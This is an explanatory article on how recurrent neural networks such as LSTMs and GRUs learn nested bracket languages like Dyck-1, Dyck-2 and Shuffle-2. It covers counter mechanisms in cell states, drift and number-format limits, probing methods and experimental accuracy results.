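# Counters and stack depth in recurrent networks trained on nested formal languages

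## What must a reader of nested brackets remember?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its state, which is all it retains of the earlier symbols. The state has a fixed size, but brackets can be nested to any depth, and one that opens at the start of a string may not be closed until hundreds of symbols later, after other brackets have opened and closed. Researchers therefore use strings of brackets to study what such networks can hold in memory. They train a network on the strings, then search its state for a count of the open brackets or for the full list of them. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and concern one kind of recurrent network, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network.

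English sentences also contain nesting, but a network can often find the right word in them from word frequencies and habits of phrasing alone. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) therefore chose an artificial language in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*.

### Four languages

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The simplest one here is $a^nb^n$, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It includes `aaabbb` but not `aabbb` or `abab`.

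Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings over a single pair of brackets. For example, `(())()` is in Dyck-1, but `())(` is not, even though it has two opening and two closing brackets. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact condition. If each `(` counts as +1 and each `)` as −1, the running total must never fall below zero and must end at zero. The total for `())(` runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the string fails at the third symbol.

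Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. `([])` and `[]([()])` are in the language, but `([)]` is not, because the `)` comes when `[` is the most recent open bracket. The grammar $S \to SS \mid (S) \mid [S] \mid \varepsilon$ generates the language, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty string. Dyck-k follows the same rule with k types of bracket.

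Shuffle-2 drops the rule that brackets of different types cannot cross. To form a Shuffle-2 string, take one Dyck-1 string of round brackets and another of square brackets, and interleave them in any way that keeps the order within each. `([)]` is legal because it interleaves `()` with `[]`. `])[(` is still illegal because both types close before they open. Every Dyck-2 string is also a Shuffle-2 string, but not the reverse. Suzgun and colleagues brought these shuffles into the study of neural networks. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) and *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) apply them to the Transformer, which has since replaced recurrent networks in most language work.

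The depth at a given position is the number of brackets that are open there. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, write it as a difference of two counts over the first $t$ symbols:

$$d(w_{1:t}) = \text{count}(w_{1:t}, \text{opening}) - \text{count}(w_{1:t}, \text{closing})$$

The table follows the string `([()])`, which is in both Dyck-2 and Shuffle-2. The third column lists the stack contents, which are the types of the open brackets in order, with the latest on the right.

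| Symbol read | Depth | Stack contents | Legal closers in Dyck-2 | Legal closers in Shuffle-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `([` | `]` | `)` and `]` |
| `(` | 3 | `([(` | `)` | `)` and `]` |
| `)` | 2 | `([` | `]` | `)` and `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | empty | none | none |

Hewitt and colleagues define Dyck-(k,m) as the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds m. This limit leaves only finitely many possible stack contents, so Dyck-(k,m) is in principle a much easier language than Dyck-k.

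### Three kinds of memory

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the incoming symbol. The current state is its only memory. Two states are enough to check whether a string has an even number of a's, but no finite number is enough to recognize $a^nb^n$, because the machine would need a different state for every possible n, and n has no upper limit.

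A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more integer counters. At each symbol it can raise a counter, lower it or reset it to zero, and it can test only whether a counter equals zero. The tutorial *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) describes a counter machine for $a^nb^n$ that adds 1 at each a, subtracts 1 at each b, and accepts if the count ends at zero. Its finite states reject any string in which an a comes after a b.

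One counter also suffices for Dyck-1, but the counting is harder than on $a^nb^n$ because the counter may change direction any number of times instead of just once. Suzgun and colleagues reserve the term "dynamic counting" for this harder case. They chose Dyck-1 because earlier experiments with LSTMs had covered only languages with one or two changes of direction. Shuffle-2 needs two counters, one for each bracket type.

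A pushdown automaton has a stack instead of counters. A stack is a list from which the machine can read or remove only the last item added. To recognize Dyck-2, the automaton puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it checks that the top item has the same type, then removes it. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end. If all the items on a stack are alike, its height is the only information it holds, so it amounts to a counter. Suzgun and colleagues define counters this way.

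A set of counters can recognize some languages that a single stack cannot. Merrill's example is $a^nb^nc^n$. Two counters can check it if one goes up on a's and down on b's, and the other goes up on b's and down on c's. A single stack cannot, because matching the a's against the b's removes the a's from the stack, leaving nothing to compare with the c's.

All of these results assume that the machine takes one step per symbol, as a recurrent network does. The assumption matters because, with unlimited time, a machine with two counters has the power of a Turing machine, the general model of computation (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*).

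### Why counting fails on two types

A reader of Dyck-2 must remember the order of the open brackets, which a stack stores. The prefixes `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, with one round and one square bracket open, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after the first and `)` after the second. No function of depth and the two counts can solve Dyck-2, because it would give the same answer for both prefixes and be wrong for one of them. Counts are enough for Shuffle-2, which permits either closing bracket after both prefixes.

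A counter machine could instead count the open round brackets at odd depths separately from those at even depths, using its finite states to track whether the current depth is odd or even. In `([` the round bracket is at depth 1 and in `[(` it is at depth 2, so the counts now differ and the machine gets both prefixes right. It solves every Dyck-2 string that never goes deeper than 2, so tests on only those strings would find no errors. It fails at depth 3, where `([[` and `[[(` each have one open round bracket at an odd depth and none at an even depth, yet need different closers. This method is a bounded shortcut, a solution that gives right answers over some range of lengths or depths without applying the rule that would extend beyond it.

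Adding counters increases the depth at which the method fails, but cannot remove the limit. With two bracket types, 20 opening brackets can produce $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 different stacks, each requiring a different sequence of closing brackets, but only 21 different pairs of counts for the two types. Merrill states more generally that the number of memory configurations a counter machine can have grows polynomially with input length, while Dyck-k with two or more types needs exponentially many.

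Researchers care about this language because every context-free language can be built from it. Context-free languages cover the nested syntax of programming languages and much of the nesting in human ones. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any such language $L$ can be written as $h(D_k \cap R)$, where $D_k$ is Dyck-k for some k, $R$ is a language that a finite automaton can recognise, and $h$ replaces each bracket with a fixed string, possibly an empty one.

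Two types of bracket can encode k types, since any larger set can be written in binary. For four types, Suzgun and colleagues write the opening brackets as `((`, `([`, `[(` and `[[`, and each closing bracket as the mirror image of its partner, so that `([` closes with `])`. A string over four types is then balanced exactly when its translation is in Dyck-2. The translation doubles the nesting depth here, and in general multiplies it by $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$.

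Sennhauser and Berwick took the theorem to mean that a system able to solve Dyck-2 can handle any context-free language. That is fair as a claim about the kind of memory required, but too strong for a trained network, which would still lack $R$ and $h$ and would have to work out which bracket string corresponds to a given input.

### The LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors from one symbol to the next, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$. Both start at zero. At each step the network computes:

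$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= [h_{t-1}, x_t] \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f u_t + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i u_t + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o u_t + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c u_t + b_c) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current symbol, and $u_t$ is $x_t$ joined end to end with the previous hidden state. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

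The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, with entries between 0 and 1. Despite its name, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, so 1 keeps an entry whole and 0 erases it. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, the new material, enters the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, from which the network computes its prediction. A gate is saturated when its value is so close to 0 or 1 that it works as a switch.

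Entries of $h$ always lie between −1 and 1, but entries of $c$ can leave this range because the equation for $c_t$ adds a new term to the old value without squashing the sum. If the forget and input gates are near 1 and the candidate is +1 or −1, an entry of $c$ moves up or down by about one at each symbol, like a counter. The older simple recurrent network has only one update, $h_t = \tanh(W u_t + b)$, which squashes everything the network retains again at every step.

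The networks in these studies are tiny by modern standards. Suzgun and colleagues used 3 to 8 hidden units (entries in each vector) in their main experiments, partly to prevent the network from memorising the training strings and partly so they could plot every unit. Sennhauser and Berwick used 2 to 50.

### Two training tasks

The first task is next-character prediction, which Gers and Schmidhuber introduced in 2001. After each symbol, the network must predict every symbol that may legally follow. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) describe the procedure in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*. The network sees only well-formed strings. It gives each symbol of the alphabet a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 is a prediction that the symbol is legal. Training reduces the squared difference between these scores and a target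 vector that has a 1 for every legal symbol and a 0 for every other.

A string counts as correct only if the whole set is right at every step, so accuracy is a stricter measure than it looks. A network that independently got each step right 99 per cent of the time would get only about 60 per cent of 50-symbol strings right.

An opening bracket is always legal, so the network only has to work out which closers are legal. In Dyck-1, the closer is legal whenever the depth is above zero, so one zero test is enough. Shuffle-2 requires a separate zero test for each bracket type. In Dyck-2, the network must tell whether any bracket is open and, if so, which type is on top of the stack. Suzgun and colleagues compared Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 by drawing the training strings for both from the same Dyck-2 grammar and changing only the targets. After the second symbol of `([])`, the Shuffle-2 target includes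 both closers, while the only closer in the Dyck-2 target is `]`. Any difference in performance therefore comes from the memory that the targets require.

At each step, the correct Dyck-2 answer depends only on the top of the stack. But when that bracket closes, the one beneath it becomes the top, and a network that has lost it cannot recover it. A network that is right at every step of every string must therefore store the whole stack, up to the greatest depth in the data.

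Some studies instead train a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Hewitt and colleagues treat a symbol as permitted if its probability is above a fixed threshold, which makes the task similar to next-character prediction.

The second task is bracket completion. Sennhauser and Berwick give the network the beginning of a Dyck-2 string, cut off just before a closing bracket, and the network has to name the type of that bracket. This requires the type of the top item on the stack, but the network never has to detect that the depth is zero, because a closing bracket is always due. With two types, guessing is right half the time, and some cases need almost no memory, because if the last symbol was an opening bracket, the answer is its partner. Sennhauser and Berwick chose their grammar's probabilities to vary the depth and the distance between partners more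 widely than equal probabilities would have done. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, a later paper that uses the same task, adds a third answer, "None", for prefixes with nothing open, so the network must also detect when the depth is zero.

A milder version of the task needs only one bit of memory at any length and depth, to record whether the number of round brackets so far is odd or even. Skachkova, Trost and Klakow, also in 2018, gave their networks complete Dyck-2 strings with only the final closing bracket missing. Suzgun and colleagues objected that success at this does not show that a network can recognise the language. A complete string has an even number of round brackets, so the missing bracket is `)` if the cut string has an odd number of them and `]` if it has an even number.

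### Reading the state with a probe

Right answers do not reveal how a network arrived at them, so researchers also examine the state directly. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression model that tries to predict a chosen quantity from the network's state. Sennhauser and Berwick proceed as follows. They train the LSTM on bracket completion, then freeze its weights so that nothing in it can change any more. They run strings through it and record the hidden and cell states. Next they label each recorded state with the quantity of interest, for example the depth at that point, and train a single new layer to predict the label from the state. Finally they measure its error on strings that they held back from training. In the simplest case the probe is a weighted sum of the entries of the state:

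$$\hat{d}_t = v \cdot [h_t, c_t] + b$$

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) introduced the name "diagnostic classifier" for such a probe in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained recurrent networks to work out bracketed sums such as `(5 - (2 + 3))`.

Unlike plotting units one by one, a probe can pick up a quantity spread over many units. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model so that the probe would read out what is already in the state rather than compute the answer itself. A powerful enough probe with access to the whole series of states could work out the depth from traces of the individual symbols, even if the network never kept a count.

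A probe's accuracy measures how well a model of that form can recover the quantity from the state, on strings like those in its test set. It needs a baseline for comparison, because if most positions in the test strings have depth 1 or 2, a probe that ignores the state and always guesses the most common depth will score well. Hupkes and colleagues go further and take high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the quantity. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the network's own predictions depend on that quantity.

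The quantity a probe predicts matters as much as its accuracy. Counting the items in a stack gives its depth, but the depth doesn't determine the contents, since a probe for depth should return 2 after both `([` and `[(`. A network that stores the complete stack could therefore pass this probe, but so could one that stores only a single integer. To distinguish the two networks, a probe has to predict the type of the bracket on top of the stack, and then the type of the one beneath it.

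## How can an LSTM cell count?

A single counter is the smallest memory that would let a probe recover depth. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2018 that one entry of an LSTM's cell state can serve as this counter. Their method follows from the equation that updates the cell state.

### Gates as switches

For a single entry, the update is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

With saturated gates and a candidate close to −1 or +1, this reduces to four operations:

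| Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | $c_{t-1} + 1$ | count up |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | $c_{t-1} - 1$ | count down |
| 1 | 0 | any | $c_{t-1}$ | hold |
| 0 | 0 | any | 0 | reset |

Large weights and biases are enough to produce these values. On Dyck-1 the network never has to hold or reset the count, so both gates can stay at 1 for every symbol. A bias of 10 and zero weights give $\sigma(10) \approx 0.99995$. The candidate needs to depend only on the symbol, and a weight of 5 for `(` and −5 for `)` gives $\tanh(\pm 5) \approx \pm 0.9999$. The next table rounds these values to ±1 and follows the string `(()())`. The output gate is also 1, so $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$.

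| Symbol read | Candidate | Cell state $c$ | Hidden state $h$ | Is `)` legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | +1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 0.96 | yes |
| `)` | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 0.96 | yes |
| `)` | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes |
| `)` | −1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The output layer only has to separate $h = 0$ from $h \geq 0.76$. For example, the score $\sigma(20h - 8)$ is below 0.001 at depth 0 and above 0.999 at every greater depth.

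Larger counts are much harder to tell apart in the hidden state, since tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(4) is 0.999. A linear probe could therefore read the depth exactly from $c$ but not from $h$. An LSTM can still imitate a counter machine, using k entries of the cell state as k counters, because a counter machine only tests whether its counters are zero. Weiss and colleagues consider comparing two counters through tanh unreliable, but they note that adding peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly, makes the comparison stable.

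The gates and the candidate also depend on the previous hidden state, so the same symbol can have different effects at different points. In $a^nba^n$, the counter must go up for each a before the b and down for each a after it. Weiss and colleagues report that LSTMs can learn to do this.

### Counting inside a squashing function

A simple recurrent network could be set up to count the same way with $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + w x_t)$, where $x_t$ is +1 for `(` and −1 for `)`. Tanh hardly changes inputs close to zero, so a small $w$ gives nearly equal steps at first. But the running total passes through tanh again at every symbol, and the amount lost each time grows roughly with the cube of the total. With $w = 0.01$, 20 opening brackets take $h$ to 0.187 instead of 0.200. The 18th closing bracket then takes $h$ below zero while two brackets are still open. If many more brackets open, $h$ levels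 off near 0.30, so its value is almost the same for 100 open brackets as for 200.

A smaller $w$ extends the range but brings neighbouring counts closer together. Weiss and colleagues conclude that training can fit $w$ to the counts in the training data, and that the method breaks down soon after counts exceed those seen in training.

Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer tanh network cannot count in binary, using the signs of its units as digits (positive for 1), if the count has three or more digits and one symbol must raise it while another lowers it, as brackets require. Binary counting would have meant that no unit had to hold a large number. In such a network, replacing the lowering symbol with the raising one adds a fixed vector to the input of tanh, whatever the previous state, and tanh preserves signs. From 1 (binary 001), raising must give 010 and lowering must give 000,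 so the middle entry of the fixed vector has to be positive. From 3 (011), raising must give 100 and lowering must give 010, so the same entry has to be negative.

In the 1990s, simple recurrent networks learned $a^nb^n$ by multiplying instead of adding. Suppose a unit's value starts at 1, halves at each a and doubles at each b. After n of each, it is back at 1, and the network can predict the end of the string. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, found a trained network that worked roughly this way. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, describe its rates of contraction and expansion as proportional, like those of a hand-built counter. They had not expected the network to spread the contraction and expansion over several hidden units. The network also developed a saddle point for the transition,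 a state that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others.

They then trained a network on a harder language, a simple form of palindrome, and found that it could copy and store a count as well as raise and lower it. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) extended this to a range of tasks. In one case, the network kept the stored count much as an explicit memory would. In others, the count remained only as a slight shift in the path of the network's state, and a later change in the path's direction depended on that shift.

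These networks do count, but halving and doubling requires very high precision. Any error present when the a's end doubles at each b, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 b's. In the additive method, the same error doesn't grow. Rodriguez and Elman (1999) accordingly describe such a network as "a limited counter" in the full title of their paper *Watching the Transients*.

### The GRU and the ReLU network

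The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which dates from 2014, is a simpler relative of the LSTM that many researchers had treated as almost equivalent to it. It has no separate cell state, and one gate $z_t$ does the work of both the forget gate and the input gate:

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Because the two shares add up to 1, the new value always lies between the old value and the candidate. The candidate is the output of a tanh, so $h$ always stays between −1 and 1. Adding one to a count would require both shares to be 1 at the same time. A known LSTM variant that ties its input gate to $1 - f_t$ cannot count in a single entry for the same reason.

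A GRU can still halve a value, with $z_t = 1/2$ and a candidate of 0, but this gate cannot double the value again, so Weiss and colleagues suggest that counting down would need a second unit. A gate is also hard to keep at exactly 1/2, because the sigmoid is steepest there. An error of 0.1 in the gate's input moves it from 0.500 to 0.525, and after 15 such steps the stored value is wrong by more than a factor of two. Since each count halves the value, that is an error of a whole count. The same input error moves a gate at $\sigma(10)$ by less than 0.00001. Saturated gates therefore tolerate small errors in the weights, which makes the LSTM's solution easier to find and keep during training. With other gate settings, a GRU becomes an ordinary tanh network, so it can also use the older method of contracting and expanding, which requires the same precision.

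The ReLU network is a simple recurrent network that replaces tanh with $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers as they are and has no upper limit. No unit can go below zero, so Weiss and colleagues give each counter two units. One adds 1 at each `(`, the other adds 1 at each `)`, and the network tests whether their difference is zero. On `(()())` both end at 3. A single unit would be enough on well-formed brackets, whose depth is never negative, but on `())` it would stop at zero instead of going to −1, and the string would look balanced. ReLU networks are hard to train because their gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, tend to explode.

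### What the trained networks did

To test whether training produces these counters, Weiss and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units to accept or reject whole strings. The training strings went up to n = 100 for $a^nb^n$ and n = 50 for $a^nb^nc^n$. For the negative examples, they drew the two or three exponents independently and ensured that at least one differed from the others. They trained each network until it made no mistakes on held-out data.

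They then tested each network on longer strings and on 1,000 random strings whose exponents differed only slightly, for example $a^{n+i}b^{n+j}$ with $i$ and $j$ between −2 and 2. In this test, $n$ went up to 200 for the first language and 150 for the second.

| Language | Network | Behaviour as n grows | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | LSTM | correct up to n = 256 | 100% |
| $a^nb^n$ | GRU | accepts $a^nb^{n+1}$ above n = 38 | 87.0% |
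| $a^nb^nc^n$ | LSTM | correct up to n = 100 | 98.6% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | GRU | already accepts $a^9b^{10}c^{12}$ | 86.9% |

If the offsets are drawn evenly from the five whole numbers between −2 and 2, only one string in five belongs to $a^nb^n$ and one in 25 to $a^nb^nc^n$. A network that rejected every string would then score about 80% and 96%. In that case, the GRU did worse than such a network on $a^nb^nc^n$, and the LSTM's 98.6% there is less impressive than its 100% on $a^nb^n$. The results for growing n are better evidence. The GRU confused neighbouring counts well inside its training range, although it had made no mistakes on the held-out data, where the exponents were rarely so close.

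Plots of the internal states give even more direct evidence. On $a^{1000}b^{1000}$, individual entries of the LSTM's cell state rise steadily during the a's and fall during the b's, even though the network gives the wrong answer at that length. On $a^{100}b^{100}c^{100}$, two entries act as counters, which matches the two-counter solution for that language. In the GRU trained on $a^nb^n$, some units may be counting over a limited range, but their values become erratic about 1,750 symbols into the 2,000-symbol string. Weiss and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in the GRU trained on $a^nb^nc^n$.

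LSTMs had learned both languages by around 2001, when Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that the LSTM outperformed earlier recurrent networks, including ones with specialised designs, on context-free languages. As far as they knew, it was also the first recurrent network to learn $a^nb^nc^n$, which no context-free grammar can generate. Gers and colleagues wrote the following year that some earlier networks had failed even on small context-free training sets, and that others had learned their training sets, in a few cases context-sensitive ones, without finding the general rule.

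In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002) trained an LSTM on $a^nb^nc^n$ with n no greater than 10, using a more elaborate rule for updating the weights. The trained network handled n = 1,000 and more, at least 100 times the training range, compared with 2 times for the same language in the 2018 experiment. An LSTM's counting range evidently depends a good deal on how precisely training sets the weights, which matters when interpreting the n = 256 result.

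### Drift

Gates that are nearly saturated make a counter that is nearly exact. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 at each a but falls by only 0.98 at each b. After n of each, it holds

$$0.99n - 0.98n = 0.01n$$

instead of zero. At n = 50 the error is half a count, and a network that draws its line halfway between 0 and 1 can no longer tell a balanced string from one with an a too many. At n = 98, the string with one extra b ends at exactly zero, because $0.99 \times 98 = 0.98 \times 99$.

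The trained LSTM failed in this way. Above n = 256 it rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$, until the error grew further. If its threshold was also half a count, its increments and decrements differed in size by only about 0.002. The network for $a^nb^nc^n$ began to accept $a^nb^{n+1}c^n$ above n = 100, and above n = 120 it stopped accepting the correct strings.

A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different error, because it shrinks the whole count at every symbol. If the steps are exactly +1 and −1 and the forget gate is always $f$, then n a's leave $1 + f + \dots + f^{n-1} = (1 - f^n)/(1 - f)$ in the cell. After n b's it holds

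$$-\frac{(1 - f^n)^2}{1 - f} \approx -(1 - f)\,n^2$$

as long as $(1-f)n$ is small. The error now grows with the square of n. For this leak alone to cost less than half a count at n = 256, $f$ would have to be within about 0.000008 of 1. The leak also pushes the count the other way, so that the network would accept strings with too few b's. Since the trained LSTM accepted strings with too many, unequal steps were probably its main fault.

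On bracket strings, the error from unequal steps grows with the number of pairs, while the error from a leak depends mostly on depth. The cell with steps of 0.99 and 0.98 is off by half a count after 50 repetitions of `()`, even though that string never goes deeper than 1. With $f = 0.99$, a cell ends almost 16 counts below zero after 50 nested pairs, but only about 0.3 below after 50 pairs side by side.

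### The number format

An LSTM running on a real computer cannot count without limit, even with perfect gates. The computer stores each entry of the cell state in a fixed number of bits, so the network has finitely many possible states and is strictly a finite automaton. Weiss and colleagues call the LSTM's counting "unbounded" and describe their networks as having finite precision, but they do not specify the arithmetic in detail.

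The vagueness of "finite precision" explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) prove that ReLU networks and GRUs with finite precision are both exactly as powerful as finite automata. Weiss and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the GRU, but they had placed the ReLU network among the more powerful machines that can count. The conflict disappears once "finite precision" is defined. A counter that goes up by 1 doesn't need fine resolution, but its range must grow with the length of the string, which is impossible with a fixed number of bits.

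Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, argue that a network includes the arithmetic it runs on, and that a theorem about real numbers may not hold for the numbers a computer uses. In one of their examples, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$ because the usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 binary digits. An ideal LSTM cell that adds 1 at each opening bracket would therefore stick at 16,777,216, or at 2,048 in the standard 16-bit format, which keeps 11 digits. In practice, drift made the LSTMs of 2018 miscount long before they reached the 32-bit limit.

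Integer formats, which engineers use to run networks more efficiently, fail differently. An 8-bit unsigned integer holds values from 0 to 255. If it wraps around after 255, then 256 open brackets are stored as 0, the same as none. If it stays at 255 instead, then after 300 opening brackets and 255 closing ones the counter is at 0 with 45 brackets still open.

Nowak and colleagues apply their approach to diagonal state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. In these models each entry of the state follows

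$$z_t = a\,z_{t-1} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ may depend on the current input to the layer but not on the layer's own state. With $a = 1$ and $b = \pm 1$ this is the same running total as in the LSTM, and it has the same ceiling. The paper itself is about modular counters, which return to zero after a fixed number of steps. The simplest is parity, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

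The number format determines what is possible here. Suppose that $a$ is never negative and that the numbers are floating-point. Applying the same update to two states then never reverses their order, because neither the arithmetic nor the rounding does. When the same update repeats, the state can therefore only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same. Since there are finitely many values, it must eventually stop changing, as the LSTM counter does at $2^{24}$. It therefore cannot alternate between "odd" and "even" indefinitely, and Nowak and colleagues prove that stacking more layers does not help.

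With unsigned integers that wrap around, the same model tracks parity easily. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, a 4-bit entry starts at 15 and adds 8 at each 1. The sum 23 wraps to 7, and adding 8 again gives 15, so the entry alternates between 15 and 7 with each 1, however long the input is. Sarrof and colleagues had claimed in 2024 that no diagonal model with non-negative multipliers and finite precision can recognise parity. Nowak and colleagues show that this holds for floating-point numbers but not for wrap-around integers.

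Floating-point models can also track parity if $a$ may be −1, because the state then flips its sign at each 1. With negative multipliers, they can recognize the same languages as models with wrap-around integers, though they may need more layers. Counting modulo 4, for example, takes two layers with signed floating-point numbers and one with integers. Neither kind of model can count modulo 3 or any other number that is not a power of 2. The paper's abstract overstates the integer result by including every even modulus, since the proofs exclude 6.

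These theorems establish which counters some choice of weights could produce. Nowak and colleagues make no claim that training would find those weights.

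## Do LSTMs trained on brackets learn counters, and do the counters stay exact?

In $a^nb^n$ the count rises and then falls only once, and the network has to detect zero only at the end. The steps up and down can therefore vary in size, as long as their totals match. In bracket strings the steps up and down have to match at every depth, because a `)` can follow a `(` at any depth and the pair must return the count to its previous value. The count can also return to zero many times in one string (three times in `()()()`), and a network that misses one of these returns makes a wrong prediction.

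### Six depths in eight units

Suzgun and colleagues trained single-layer networks on next-character prediction, with 3 hidden units for Dyck-1, 4 for Shuffle-2 and 8 for Shuffle-6. Each training set had 10,000 distinct strings of 2 to 50 symbols, or 30,000 for Shuffle-6. They tested the networks on 5,000 new strings in the same length range and on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, and ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the median accuracy on the longer strings, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

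| Language | LSTM | GRU | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100% (99.98–100) | 84.38% (67.68–95.58) | 7.19% (0.06–24.44) |
| Shuffle-2 | 99.35% (96.84–99.98) | 93.12% (83.70–95.18) | 2.75% (0.54–25.58) |
| Shuffle-6 | 98.14% (82.92–99.72) | 85.14% (51.96–97.30) | 0.15% (0–0.64) |

The simple networks did not learn their training sets, with median accuracy between 44% and 59%. The GRUs learned theirs, and their median accuracy on new strings of up to 50 symbols was above 99.8% for all three languages. They differed clearly from the LSTMs only on the longer strings.

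Nine of the ten LSTMs trained on Dyck-1 made no mistakes on the longer strings, and the tenth got one string wrong. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting", but the test strings are too shallow to show that the counting is unbounded. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, generated Dyck-1 strings in the same way and measured their depth. The maximum depth of a string averaged 8.5 in the training range and 14.3 in the range of 52 to 100 symbols. By comparison, the string $a^{50}b^{50}$, which is also 100 symbols long, takes the count to 50.

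The shuffle results also don't show how the networks would handle crossing brackets such as `([)]`. Suzgun and colleagues drew both the training and test strings for Shuffle-2 from the Dyck-2 grammar, in which brackets of different types never cross. The targets still required a separate count for each type.

The cell states support the counting explanation. In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight units follow the depths of the six bracket types, one unit per type, in even steps. In some cases Suzgun and colleagues also found units that count the symbols read so far. The task doesn't require that count, since the legal closers depend only on the six depths. Other researchers have seen units that count length in LSTMs trained for machine translation.

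### Plots and probes

Plotting a unit's value against depth shows how the network stores depth. In the Shuffle-6 plots, each of the six units tracks one depth, as a counter built from the cell-state equation would. A plot can also show if the step shrinks at greater depth or the unit fails to return to zero. A probe gives only an error figure, which doesn't distinguish a counter from any other state from which the probe can compute the depth equally well.

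Suppose one unit counts opening brackets and another counts all symbols. Depth is twice the first count minus the second, so a linear probe on the cell state would recover it perfectly even though neither unit tracks it. The network's own output layer could hardly do the same subtraction, because it receives both counts through tanh.

A plot of single units can miss a count that the network spreads over several units. If one unit holds the sum of the round and square depths and another holds their difference, neither unit's plot matches either depth, but a linear probe recovers both. With a probe, researchers can also measure the fit on thousands of new strings. Suzgun and colleagues plotted a few strings, for networks they had picked for their perfect accuracy, and judged the fit by eye.

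Counters are easier to identify in smaller networks. Suzgun and colleagues found that an LSTM with a single hidden unit can learn Dyck-1, and one with two units can learn Shuffle-2. A single-unit LSTM carries only one number and a squashed copy of it, so it must store everything it retains about the open brackets there. In their plot, this number rises at each `(` and falls at each `)`.

### Strings of a thousand symbols

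In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) kept the training range of 2 to 50 symbols but tested on Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 symbols. They trained ten LSTMs and ten GRUs with one unit each. They also trained 30 ReLU networks and kept the best ten, because many of the others had not learned the language at all. The table gives averages over the ten networks of each kind. The last column is the position of the first wrong prediction in a 1,000-symbol string.

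| Network | Accuracy at 52–100 symbols | First failure at 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 916.8 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 871.7 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 472.5 |

None of the LSTMs or GRUs got even one of the 100 long strings entirely right. One ReLU network got four.

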